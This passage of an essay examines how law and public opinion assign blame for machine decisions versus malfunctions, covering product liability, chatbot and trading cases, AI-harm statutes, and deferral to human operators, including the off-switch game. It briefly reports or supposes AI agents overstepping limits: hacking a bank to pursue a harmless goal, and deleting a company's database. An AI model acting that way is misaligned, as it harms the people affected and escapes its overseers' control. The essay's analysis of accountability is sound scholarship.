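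The verdict is therefore poor evidence about whether jurors punish a machine's choice more than its breakdown, because this jury compared a human driver's conduct with a company's. The facts about the people involved probably mattered too. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, by contrast, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

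### The new European rules

The European Union is replacing its 1985 product liability rules. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Vans already on the market by then stay under the old rules, even if they hit someone years later. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so an injured cyclist in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on that country's existing law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could.

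The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it is built into a van or delivered over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The 1985 directive also used a single test based on expectations, so European legislation has never had the Restatement's separate tests for manufacturing and design defects, although some national courts distinguish the two.

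Judges must now also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Suppose the van learns on the road to crowd cyclists. If the defect comes from software still under the maker's control, the maker cannot escape liability by proving that the van behaved well on the day of sale. This narrows Matthias's responsibility gap in compensation, because someone must compensate the victim even when no one deserves blame. A gap can remain, since a maker can generally avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states have some freedom to remove that defence.

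The rules of proof differ across the four accidents. A court must presume a defect if the victim shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm in ordinary circumstances. This presumption covers the burst line and probably the lost braking command. The court must also presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

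For the mistaken shadow, the cyclist might rely on another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The presumptions fit the swerve least well, because the cyclist could prove exactly what the software did and the court would still have to decide whether cyclists are entitled to expect that a van won't injure them to spare two pedestrians. Companies may rebut any of these presumptions.

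The directive therefore defines a defect the same way for faults and choices but makes defects easier to prove for victims of obvious malfunctions. It provides only for compensation, not for awards like the $200 million with which an American jury can punish a company's choices. However, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a company owes the victim. If a case like *Benavides* arose under the directive, Tesla would owe the victims all of their compensation instead of 33%, and would itself have to recover any contribution from McGee.

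## How the law turns a machine's act into someone's conduct

Product liability covers people hurt by something a company sold. It offers little to a traveller who buys a ticket on a chatbot's bad advice, or to a trader whose software accepts a ruinous price. In such cases, courts and legislators often treat the machine's act as if a person had done it, then decide which person or firm is responsible for it. Some legal scholars would judge the delivery van's choices in the same way.

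### The reasonable computer

The law professor Ryan Abbott argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that strict liability can discourage companies from replacing people with safer machines. Suppose human drivers would injure fourteen people a year, five of them through carelessness, while a driverless fleet would injure six, and each injury costs $100,000. A company that employs drivers pays only for their negligence, or $500,000. Under strict liability, a company with the driverless fleet would pay for all six injuries, or $600,000, so the more dangerous fleet would be cheaper to run.

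Abbott would require the victim to prove negligence once a supplier has shown that its computer is safer than a reasonable person doing the same work. The court would then look at what the computer did instead of how engineers designed it. The supplier would still pay if the computer's conduct was negligent. Abbott suggests that courts should eventually judge people who do such work by what a reasonable computer would have done.

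Under this proposal, the burst brake line would presumably stay under strict liability, because brakes don't replace a person's judgment. The swerve and the mistake about the shadow involve such judgment, so the cyclist would have to prove that a reasonable driver would have done better. Abbott's comparison of machines with humans would therefore make a machine's choice easier to defend than its breakdown. The comparison could also be hard to apply. A careful driver would rarely mistake a cyclist for a shadow, so the van might look negligent in that accident even if it has far fewer accidents than careful drivers do.

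Courts would also have to decide which machines to judge this way. In *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019), the legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn argues that a system's autonomy is a poor test on its own, since even a robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own route. Chagal-Feferkorn would ask instead whether the aims of product liability, such as encouraging safer design, make sense for the system in question. Those aims fit the dropped braking command, which better code would have prevented. They fit less well when a trained model makes a decision that no reasonable test would have revealed, although the threat of liability could still persuade a company to test longer or release the van later.

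Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Officials use the principles when they authorise and monitor vehicles, so this human benchmark doesn't determine who pays for a particular crash.

Under the Act, a self-driving vehicle also commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drove itself. The regulator can instead fine the company that took responsibility for the vehicle, or suspend its authorisation. In 2025 the government said it would bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

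An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay compensation when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A British cyclist would therefore probably not need to find out whether the accident resulted from the van's decision to swerve or from a burst brake line.

### A chatbot's promise

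When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a web page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid about C$1,630 for two flights, applied for the discount and did not get it.

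In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. Because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, it had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

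Nobody established why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Someone might have loaded an outdated policy, or a language model might have generated a false one. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need an explanation, because it held the airline to the same duty whether the information came from a chatbot or a static web page.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. It is also based on the airline's own carelessness, so it doesn't settle whether a company would be liable if it had taken every reasonable precaution and its chatbot still misled a customer.

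### What the programmer knew

Contract law poses a harder problem, because whether a deal is valid can depend on what one side knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 cryptocurrency trades that computer programs made without human involvement.

Quoine ran an exchange. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched market prices from other exchanges. The program stopped working properly, and few orders remained on the exchange. The trading firm B2C2 had software that fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04, if it got too little information from the exchange.

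On 19 April Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known about it. B2C2's software could not know anything in the relevant sense, so the court considered what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known between writing the program and the trades. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the preset price, and whether he had tried to exploit that.

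The majority said no. Boonen had set the price partly to keep the program running and mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He could have known of the customers' mistake only by foreseeing "a perfect storm of events". The majority also found that the customers were mistaken about whether the platform would work properly, not about the terms of the contracts. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

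Quoine's pricing program had malfunctioned, while B2C2's software had worked as designed in deciding to charge 250 times the market rate. Quoine lost the case. The judges examined what a person had known and what the parties had agreed, and did not treat Quoine's malfunction as worse than B2C2's extreme price.

The majority's method of looking into the programmer's mind depends on B2C2's software always giving the same output for the same input. It makes less sense for a program that learns its own prices. One of the judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental mistake, so the trades should not stand. That test could apply to a program whose maker had no relevant thoughts.

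### Standards that don't depend on intention

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a similar approach in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer intended or knew. AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a company might escape such a rule by replacing an employee with a program.

Ayres and Balkin would close this loophole with objective standards, which courts already use for people. A court can presume that someone intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. It can also require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, whatever the person had in mind. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would have to meet these standards, not the program.

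Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the US, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rule protects public debate, because people who fear lawsuits may keep quiet. A chatbot has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin would treat its false statement more like an injury from a badly designed product. A critic could reply that the chatbot's developers do fear lawsuits and might make it refuse to discuss politicians, so users would lose a source of information.

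The lack of intention also causes trouble in hacking law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate subcommittee in 2026 that existing hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. A violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires that a person intentionally access a computer. If a user gives an AI agent a harmless goal and it breaks into a bank's computers, perhaps nobody intended the break-in. Presuming that the user or developer intended the foreseeable consequences might be fair in a claim for damages, but it would be harder to justify sending someone to prison on that basis.

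### Closing off an excuse

Under California's AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, set out in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has applied since January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) described the bill as a guardrail that would keep working as the technology changed.

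AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis discusses the bill alongside the state's ordinary negligence rule, under which people are liable for injuries they cause by not taking reasonable care. The cyclist would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other legal wrong, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

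The van's maker could not argue in a Californian court that it was not responsible because the van chose to swerve, but it could argue that months of testing had given no sign that the van would do so. The arguments are similar, but the second is about the company's conduct, and the cyclist's lawyers can answer it by showing that the tests were poor.

California bars defendants from arguing that a machine acted autonomously. This excuse is plausible only for machine decisions, since nobody would claim that a brake hose acted autonomously when it burst. Removing it means that harms from machine decisions are treated the same as harms from malfunctions, not punished more severely. It also limits what companies can gain in court by blaming their software, though they can still do so in press releases.

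The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, has attacked the same excuse without a new law. Zweifel-Keegan reports that at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson criticised companies for describing AI agents as if they were people to avoid liability. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) also reports Ferguson as saying that audit trails had contradicted companies' claims that their systems had escaped human control.

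Ferguson's argument is most convincing when an AI agent has followed its instructions, and less so when somebody asks for one thing and the agent chooses a harmful way to provide it. Carro and Lagnado's participants saw a large difference between an AI that hacked a bank on request and one that chose to do so itself. A company can still be held responsible for what it let the agent do, such as when it gives the agent passwords it doesn't need.

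Ferguson does not think developers should be liable for everything, either. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service, because he did not think a developer was liable just for making a product that customers could misuse. Brinsa notes that the 2026 remarks show how the chair hopes to enforce existing law but are not law themselves. Still, the agency has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR after several incidents with AI agents that year.

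### Dividing fault over a decision

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) bars the excuse for a narrower set of harms and adds rules on how companies share the fault. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about people's jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public services. Using such technology does not excuse a company from any duty under state or federal law.

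If a decision is discriminatory, a court must divide the fault between the developer of the technology and the "deployer", the business that used it, with none assigned to the technology itself. Suppose an employer rejects a woman because a vendor's software ranks women lower, and she loses $100,000. If the court assigns 70% of the fault to the employer and 30% to the vendor, the employer owes her $70,000 and the vendor owes her $30,000. The vendor owes nothing under this rule if the employer used the software in a way that the vendor had not intended, advertised or agreed to.

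The vendor and the employer generally cannot use a contract to shift the cost of their own discrimination to each other. Otherwise, a large vendor could make every small employer promise to cover the vendor's losses. But the law adds no requirement that either company pay the other's share, so the applicant could lose the employer's $70,000 share if the employer went bankrupt.

US courts have also allowed claims against vendors under agency law, which applies when one party acts on behalf of another. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes how a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In her 2024 ruling, Judge Rita Lin distinguished software that takes part in deciding whom to reject from a tool that mechanically applies an employer's criteria.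 The machine's role in the decision therefore affected which company could be liable, but not how severely the court would punish it.

Colorado's law also gives people rights before anyone proves discrimination. Businesses must tell people that they use the technology and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain its role. Where commercially reasonable, they must offer a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision and doesn't simply defer to the software.

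Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC (2026) argued that federal regulation overrides the law the bill replaces, the state's Artificial Intelligence Act, wherever the two conflict. It objected that the Act seemed to make companies alter what their models produce. That objection has less force against the new law's rules about notices and fault.

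### The European rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is the clearest example of a rule aimed at decisions and not at faults. The text adopted in 2016 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if:

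- it is necessary for a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application because of the applicant's low credit score. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even if the score is accurate and the software works perfectly. If a bug deletes the application instead, the software has not made a decision, and the applicant must rely on other rules, such as those on keeping data accurate and secure.

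Companies can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final choice. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

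Breaching Article 22 can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is twice the maximum for breaching the regulation's specific rules on data security. But the higher maximum applies to all the rights that the regulation gives individuals, including the right to see their own data, and to serious security failures that breach the regulation's basic principles. It therefore doesn't show that the EU punishes machine decisions more than malfunctions. Article 22 mainly distinguishes a machine's decision from a human's, since a bank clerk could reject the same application without triggering it.

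### Finding someone to answer

The law mainly tries to hold a person or firm responsible for what a machine does, and there is little sign that it punishes a machine's decisions more harshly than its malfunctions. Moffatt would have received the same refund if an employee had mistyped the policy on a web page. European and Colorado law have separate rules for automated decisions, but these mostly require companies to justify, explain or review them. The large penalties in cases such as *Benavides* depend on what people at the company knew and did.

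This gives the agency view little support. It better fits the view that a machine's choices belong to its makers, though imperfectly, because the law often holds someone responsible for a choice they never made. A British insurer pays for the van's swerve though it chose nothing, and Air Canada probably never decided to mislead grieving passengers. Such rules also suit people who think only the harm should count, because victims get paid without an argument over what the machine was doing.

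All of these rules depend on finding somebody to hold responsible. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to classify AI systems as medieval English law classified dogs and wild animals. The classification would depend on how dangerous a system is and whether anyone can answer for it. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, because it does limited harm and has a clear owner. A system that drives a car or prioritises emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and modified is like a fox, which has no owner.

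An owner can be liable for a dog's bite without anyone deciding whether the dog was to blame, but a wolf has no owner to sue. A dangerous system that nobody controls, such as a network of AI agents that earns money and creates more agents, is like the wolf. Liability may be uncertain even when a system's origins are known. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in the law on AI agents, especially for the companies that develop the models.

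## Whether handing the decision to a person solves the problem

Having a person make a decision is one way to ensure that somebody can answer for it. Under deferral, a system hands the decision to a person or waits for approval instead of acting. For example, a delivery van stuck behind a parked lorry might ask a remote operator whether to cross into the oncoming lane. If people resent machines for choosing whom to endanger, deferral could remove the cause of that resentment. But it prevents injuries only if the person decides better than the machine would have, and in time.

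### Preferring an adviser

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray tested whether people want machines to make life-and-death decisions. In one study, about 240 people read that either a human driver or a computer program would make such decisions in a new car. On a five-point scale of acceptability, the human averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80.

Bad results cannot fully explain the objection. In another study, either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp chose risky surgery for a child, and the surgery cured him. Participants still found it less acceptable for the computer to make the decision (2.71) than for the doctor to make it (3.43).

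Giving HealthComp an expressive voice and a claim to have emotions made no significant difference. Better performance helped when people could compare HealthComp directly with a doctor. Only 7% chose HealthComp when both made decisions that turned out well 75% of the time, but 72% did when HealthComp's rate was 95%. But when each participant rated just one decision-maker, the higher success rate did not make HealthComp significantly more acceptable.

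Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people who should decide about the surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor advised by HealthComp. Bigman and Gray urge caution about this small study, but it suggests that most people will accept a machine's help if a human has the final say.

Some people are wary of AI even when it only gives advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with 2,604 people. Participants distrusted utilitarian advisers, meaning those more willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good, and expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian.

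This research compares machines with humans, not decisions with malfunctions, but it does support deferral as a response to people's dislike of machines deciding.

### When to hand over

A van that asked about everything would never finish its round. The simplest rule compares the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of asking. Suppose a wrong decision costs *L*, the machine decides wrongly with probability *m*, the person decides wrongly with probability *h*, and waiting costs *D*. The system should defer when

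*m* × *L* > *h* × *L* + *D*, which is the same as *m* > *h* + *D* / *L*

Suppose crossing into the oncoming lane at the wrong moment costs $10,000 on average. The van misjudges 3% of gaps in the oncoming traffic and the operator misjudges 1%, but waiting for the operator costs $50 in late parcels and blocked traffic. Crossing without asking has an expected cost of $300. Asking costs $100 for the operator's errors plus $50 for the wait, or $150, so the van should ask. It should cross without asking only if its chance of error is 1.5% or less.

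Now suppose the van has one second to avoid a crash, and a wrong decision costs $1 million. The van errs 10% of the time, while an operator who has just looked up errs 40% of the time. The expected cost is $100,000 if the van acts and $400,000 if it asks the operator, even before counting the delay. The high stakes that people often cite as a reason to involve a human also make the human's mistakes more expensive.

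### Learning when to defer

The rule depends on how often the person errs in similar situations. Many systems don't account for this and request help whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. The table shows how this can go wrong, leaving aside any harm from delay.

| Conditions | Van is right | Operator is right | Who decides if the van asks below 80% | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
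| Daylight | 90% | 96% | Van | Operator |
| Dusk | 70% | 60% | Operator | Van |

If half the decisions come at dusk, the fixed threshold produces the right decision 75% of the time. The van alone would be right 80% of the time, and the operator alone 78%. Giving each decision to whichever is better at it would raise the figure to 83%.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, presents a way to train a system to decide when to defer to a person. Each training example includes the correct answer and a human expert's answer. The system treats "defer" as one more possible answer, and training rewards it for deferring on examples the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it learns to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the system is.

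The method depends on the expert staying as accurate as their record shows. An operator who labelled pictures carefully for an hour may do much worse after six hours of watching a van that rarely needs help. The system would then hand over decisions to an operator who is less accurate than they were during its training.

### The off-switch game

Mozannar and Sontag's method assumes there is a correct answer to learn. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot that is unsure what people want. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide whether to let it act or switch it off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth zero. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a range of possible values and their probabilities.

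A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth the average of *U* or zero, whichever is larger, and this is never less than the value of the robot's other options:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

E means the expected value. The inequality holds because the larger of *U* and zero can never be less than either. The robot gains by waiting when the action might turn out good or bad, but not when it already knows which.

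Suppose a robot's action has an 80% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 points of harm. Acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting for a human to decide is worth 8 if the human always allows the good action and stops the harmful one. But if the human makes the wrong call with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*. The robot should wait only if the human errs less than a third of the time, or less than a quarter of the time if waiting itself does 1 point of harm.

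The case for having a machine wait for a person's decision depends on that person being competent to make it. The case is strongest when the question is what somebody wants, such as whether a customer would rather get a parcel late or have it left in the rain. A remote operator does not have the same advantage over the machine in telling a cyclist from a shadow at dusk.

### The four vans

Deferral would have done little in the four accidents from the beginning.

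| Cause | Would the van ask for help? | Could a person help? |
|---|---|---|
| Burst brake line | Yes, if it detected the falling pressure | Perhaps by steering, but not by braking |
| Coding error | Probably not, since the software has issued its command | Yes, with a separate brake control |
| Mistaken shadow | No, if the software is confident that the road is clear | Yes, if already watching the road |
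| Swerve | It could, because it has recognised the conflict | Hardly ever, with about a second left |

The mistaken shadow shows that the rule can fail when a van is overconfident, because the van will underestimate *m* and never hand the decision to a person. People most want a human to make decisions like the swerve, but a human has almost no time to make them. Deferral works better for slower decisions, such as whether to pass the lorry.

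### Blame for holding back

A machine that hands a decision to a person does nothing while it waits, and people might blame it for that. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, describe experiments that use a scenario set in a coal mine, where a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Earlier work had found that people blamed a robot more for letting the four die than for diverting the train, and blamed a human more for diverting it.

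*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) used similar stories in Japan and the US. The table gives average blame on a scale from none to the most possible.

| Experiment | Robot acted | Robot held back | Human acted | Human held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment | 24 | 31 | 48 | 28 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment | 34 | 39 | 50 | 32 |
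| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 36 | 30 | 38 | 22 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US | 42 | 24 | 41 | 14 |

The first two rows support the earlier finding, but only for a robot that looked mechanical in the pictures beside the story. When the robot looked human, people judged it much as they judged the repairman. Malle and Scheutz's second experiment, with 941 people, did not replicate the result, as participants blamed even the mechanical robot more for acting than for not acting.

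Komatsu and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for holding back, though the difference was not statistically significant in the American sample alone. They suggest that people readily understand why a person would be reluctant to kill a miner, but do not extend the same understanding to a robot. A designer choosing between two versions of one robot, however, needs to compare acting with holding back. In these later experiments, people blamed the robot less for holding back than for acting, by 6 points in one experiment and 19 in the other.

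The robots in these stories didn't ask anyone for help, so holding back is not quite deferral, but a van whose operator fails to answer is in much the same position. The stories also provide little evidence about how people judge malfunctions, because the train's brakes had failed in every version and participants judged only what the robot or repairman did next.

In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments with 3,752 people in which doing nothing was not an option. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. Across the experiments, participants judged robots more harshly than humans for saving those who had caused the accident, but not significantly more harshly for saving the innocent. When everyone was equally innocent or equally at fault, participants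 were harsher on the robot only if it saved one person instead of two.

These results complicate the case for handing decisions to a person. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a machine deciding, even when the outcome was good. Sundvall and colleagues asked about particular decisions, and found that people judged a robot little or no more harshly than a human when they approved of the decision. A designer therefore has less reason to hand over a decision that has a widely accepted answer. If every option looks bad, handing over the decision mainly determines who gets blamed.

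### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way. The operator has little control over an automated system but is closest to the accident, and so takes blame that might otherwise have fallen on the system and its makers.

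One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Avery recounts in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* that a faulty device made the autopilot disconnect. The airline already knew of the fault and was replacing the device in its other aircraft. The pilots, suddenly in control, made a series of fatal errors, and the public and the official report focused on them. The handover began with a malfunction, so a person can take the blame for a machine's breakdown as well as for its decision.

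Avery argues that people perform badly after a handover for four connected reasons: they become complacent, their attention wanders, their skills fade, and they trust the machine too much. To test whether jurors allow for this, Avery ran experiments about an accident in a partly automated car and a racially biased bail decision made with the help of an algorithm.

When a machine handed over to a person, participants put most of the fault on that person rather than on the machine, its developers or the company, even when the person had almost no chance of doing well. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. They assigned more fault to entities that seemed more capable of morality. Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias" and found that teaching people about handovers might partly correct it. The experiments did not compare decisions with malfunctions, but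 they suggest that handing a decision to a person can shift blame onto them without giving them much control.

The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe is a less clear case. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, so she had more control than the term "crumple zone" implies. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and left her to monitor a car that seldom required her to intervene.

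### When the AI was right

For surgery, most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred that a machine advise a human who makes the final decision. This arrangement can be worse for the human than having no machine at all. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented malpractice cases to more than 1,300 people. Participants saw a radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it.

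AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that two groups, of 652 and 682 people, read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions the AI missed it too, and in one there was no AI. The study therefore compares doctors in different circumstances, not machines with humans or decisions with malfunctions.

A larger study suggests that an AI's opinion also affects how people judge treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor chose her chemotherapy dose. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The table shows how reasonable 1,202 American adults thought the doctor's decision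 was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Americans rated the doctor's decision about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI agreed with it, whichever dose the doctor gave. Among 1,358 German adults, the AI's agreement added 0.3 points for the standard dose and almost nothing for the nonstandard one. The study also compares doctors with one another.

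If judges and jurors react this way, doctors have a reason to defer to the machine even when they officially have the final say. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, and ten of them show a real bleed. A radiologist who always agrees misses none of the bleeds but sends 90 healthy people for further tests. A colleague who uses independent judgment spares 80 of those people but misses one bleed. The patient with the missed bleed may sue, while the 80 will probably never know they avoided unnecessary tests. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, makes a similar point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, saying that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too serious.

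The researchers found that jurors blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI made mistakes, and also when the radiologist had read the scan twice. In an experiment published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a bleed that an AI had flagged and a radiologist had dismissed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

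Reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer may be a sensible precaution, because it lets the radiologist form an independent opinion. But the second reading reduced the blame even though, in both versions, the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage.

### Who decides when to ask

The deferral rule depends on numbers that somebody has to choose, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the van's makers price a delay at $50, the van refers the decision about the oncoming lane to a person whenever its own chance of error exceeds 1.5%. At $200, the threshold rises to 3%. A van that errs 2% of the time would therefore defer at $50 but decide for itself at $200. Over 10,000 encounters, there would be 200 wrong decisions if the van decides and 100 if it defers. The company gains from faster deliveries, while the oncoming drivers bear much of the risk.

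Deciding when a van should defer to a person is therefore a trade-off made in advance, like setting its passing distance or braking delay. Staffing is part of that trade-off. If one operator looks after fifty vans instead of ten, the vans wait longer and the operator makes more mistakes. Both changes make asking the operator less worthwhile under the rule, so a company could cut its staff and then correctly calculate that its vans should rarely ask.

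The makers also have to decide what the van does while it waits. Stopping is often safest, but not on a railway crossing. The Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which its designers had meant as a safe fallback. A van that hands over one second before a collision will keep going straight unless somebody intervenes, so its makers have in effect chosen that course. If a machine's choices belong to its makers, they remain answerable for this one, even if the operator was the last person who could have changed it.

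### What real deferral requires

A handover lets a person make the decision only if it leaves them enough time. A van at 30 mph covers 44 feet every second. If a remote operator needs five seconds to understand the scene and respond, the handover has to start at least 220 feet before the hazard, unless the van stops first.

The operator also needs information. A bare "take over" message is much less useful than one showing what the van has detected, which courses are open and how often the software is wrong in such light. The operator should also be able to see the road directly, because a display of only what the software recognised would leave out the cyclist it misclassified as a shadow.

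The operator has authority only if their choice changes what the van does and the company does not punish them for causing delays or for overruling software that later proves right. The radiologists in the mock trials could overrule the AI, but doing so carried a legal risk that might discourage them.

Finally, the person has to be competent at the moment of handover, which requires practice, rest and a manageable number of requests. Someone who approves hundreds of routine requests a day, as a user of a commercial AI agent might, can easily approve a bad one out of habit. A company can check for this by inserting test cases with known errors and measuring how often its operators catch them.

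None of the experiments on blame described here measured whether deferral prevents injuries. A trial could randomly assign vans to act alone or to hand the decision to an operator, then count every injury, including those that happen while a van is waiting. If vans acting alone caused ten injuries per million trips and deferral prevented a fifth of them, researchers would need about 35 million trips in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Near misses are more common, so researchers could get a result sooner by counting those instead, if near misses predict injuries.

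This would be easier to test in radiology, where researchers could collect scans whose correct diagnosis is already known. Radiologists would read them without AI, once with the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing that result. The researchers would count missed bleeds and unnecessary follow-up tests in each case, then ask mock jurors to judge the misses. If reading twice lowered the jurors' blame but radiologists missed just as many bleeds, the second reading would protect radiologists from blame without protecting their patients.

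## What follows for AI agents that act on their own

An AI agent is useful because it takes many steps without supervision, so a company can't hand every step to a person. A harmful step usually looks like a choice, since the agent selected a command and ran it. But the harm may also depend on the agent's training, what access it had and which checks were missing. All of these contributed when an agent deleted a small software company's database in April 2026.

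### Nine seconds at PocketOS

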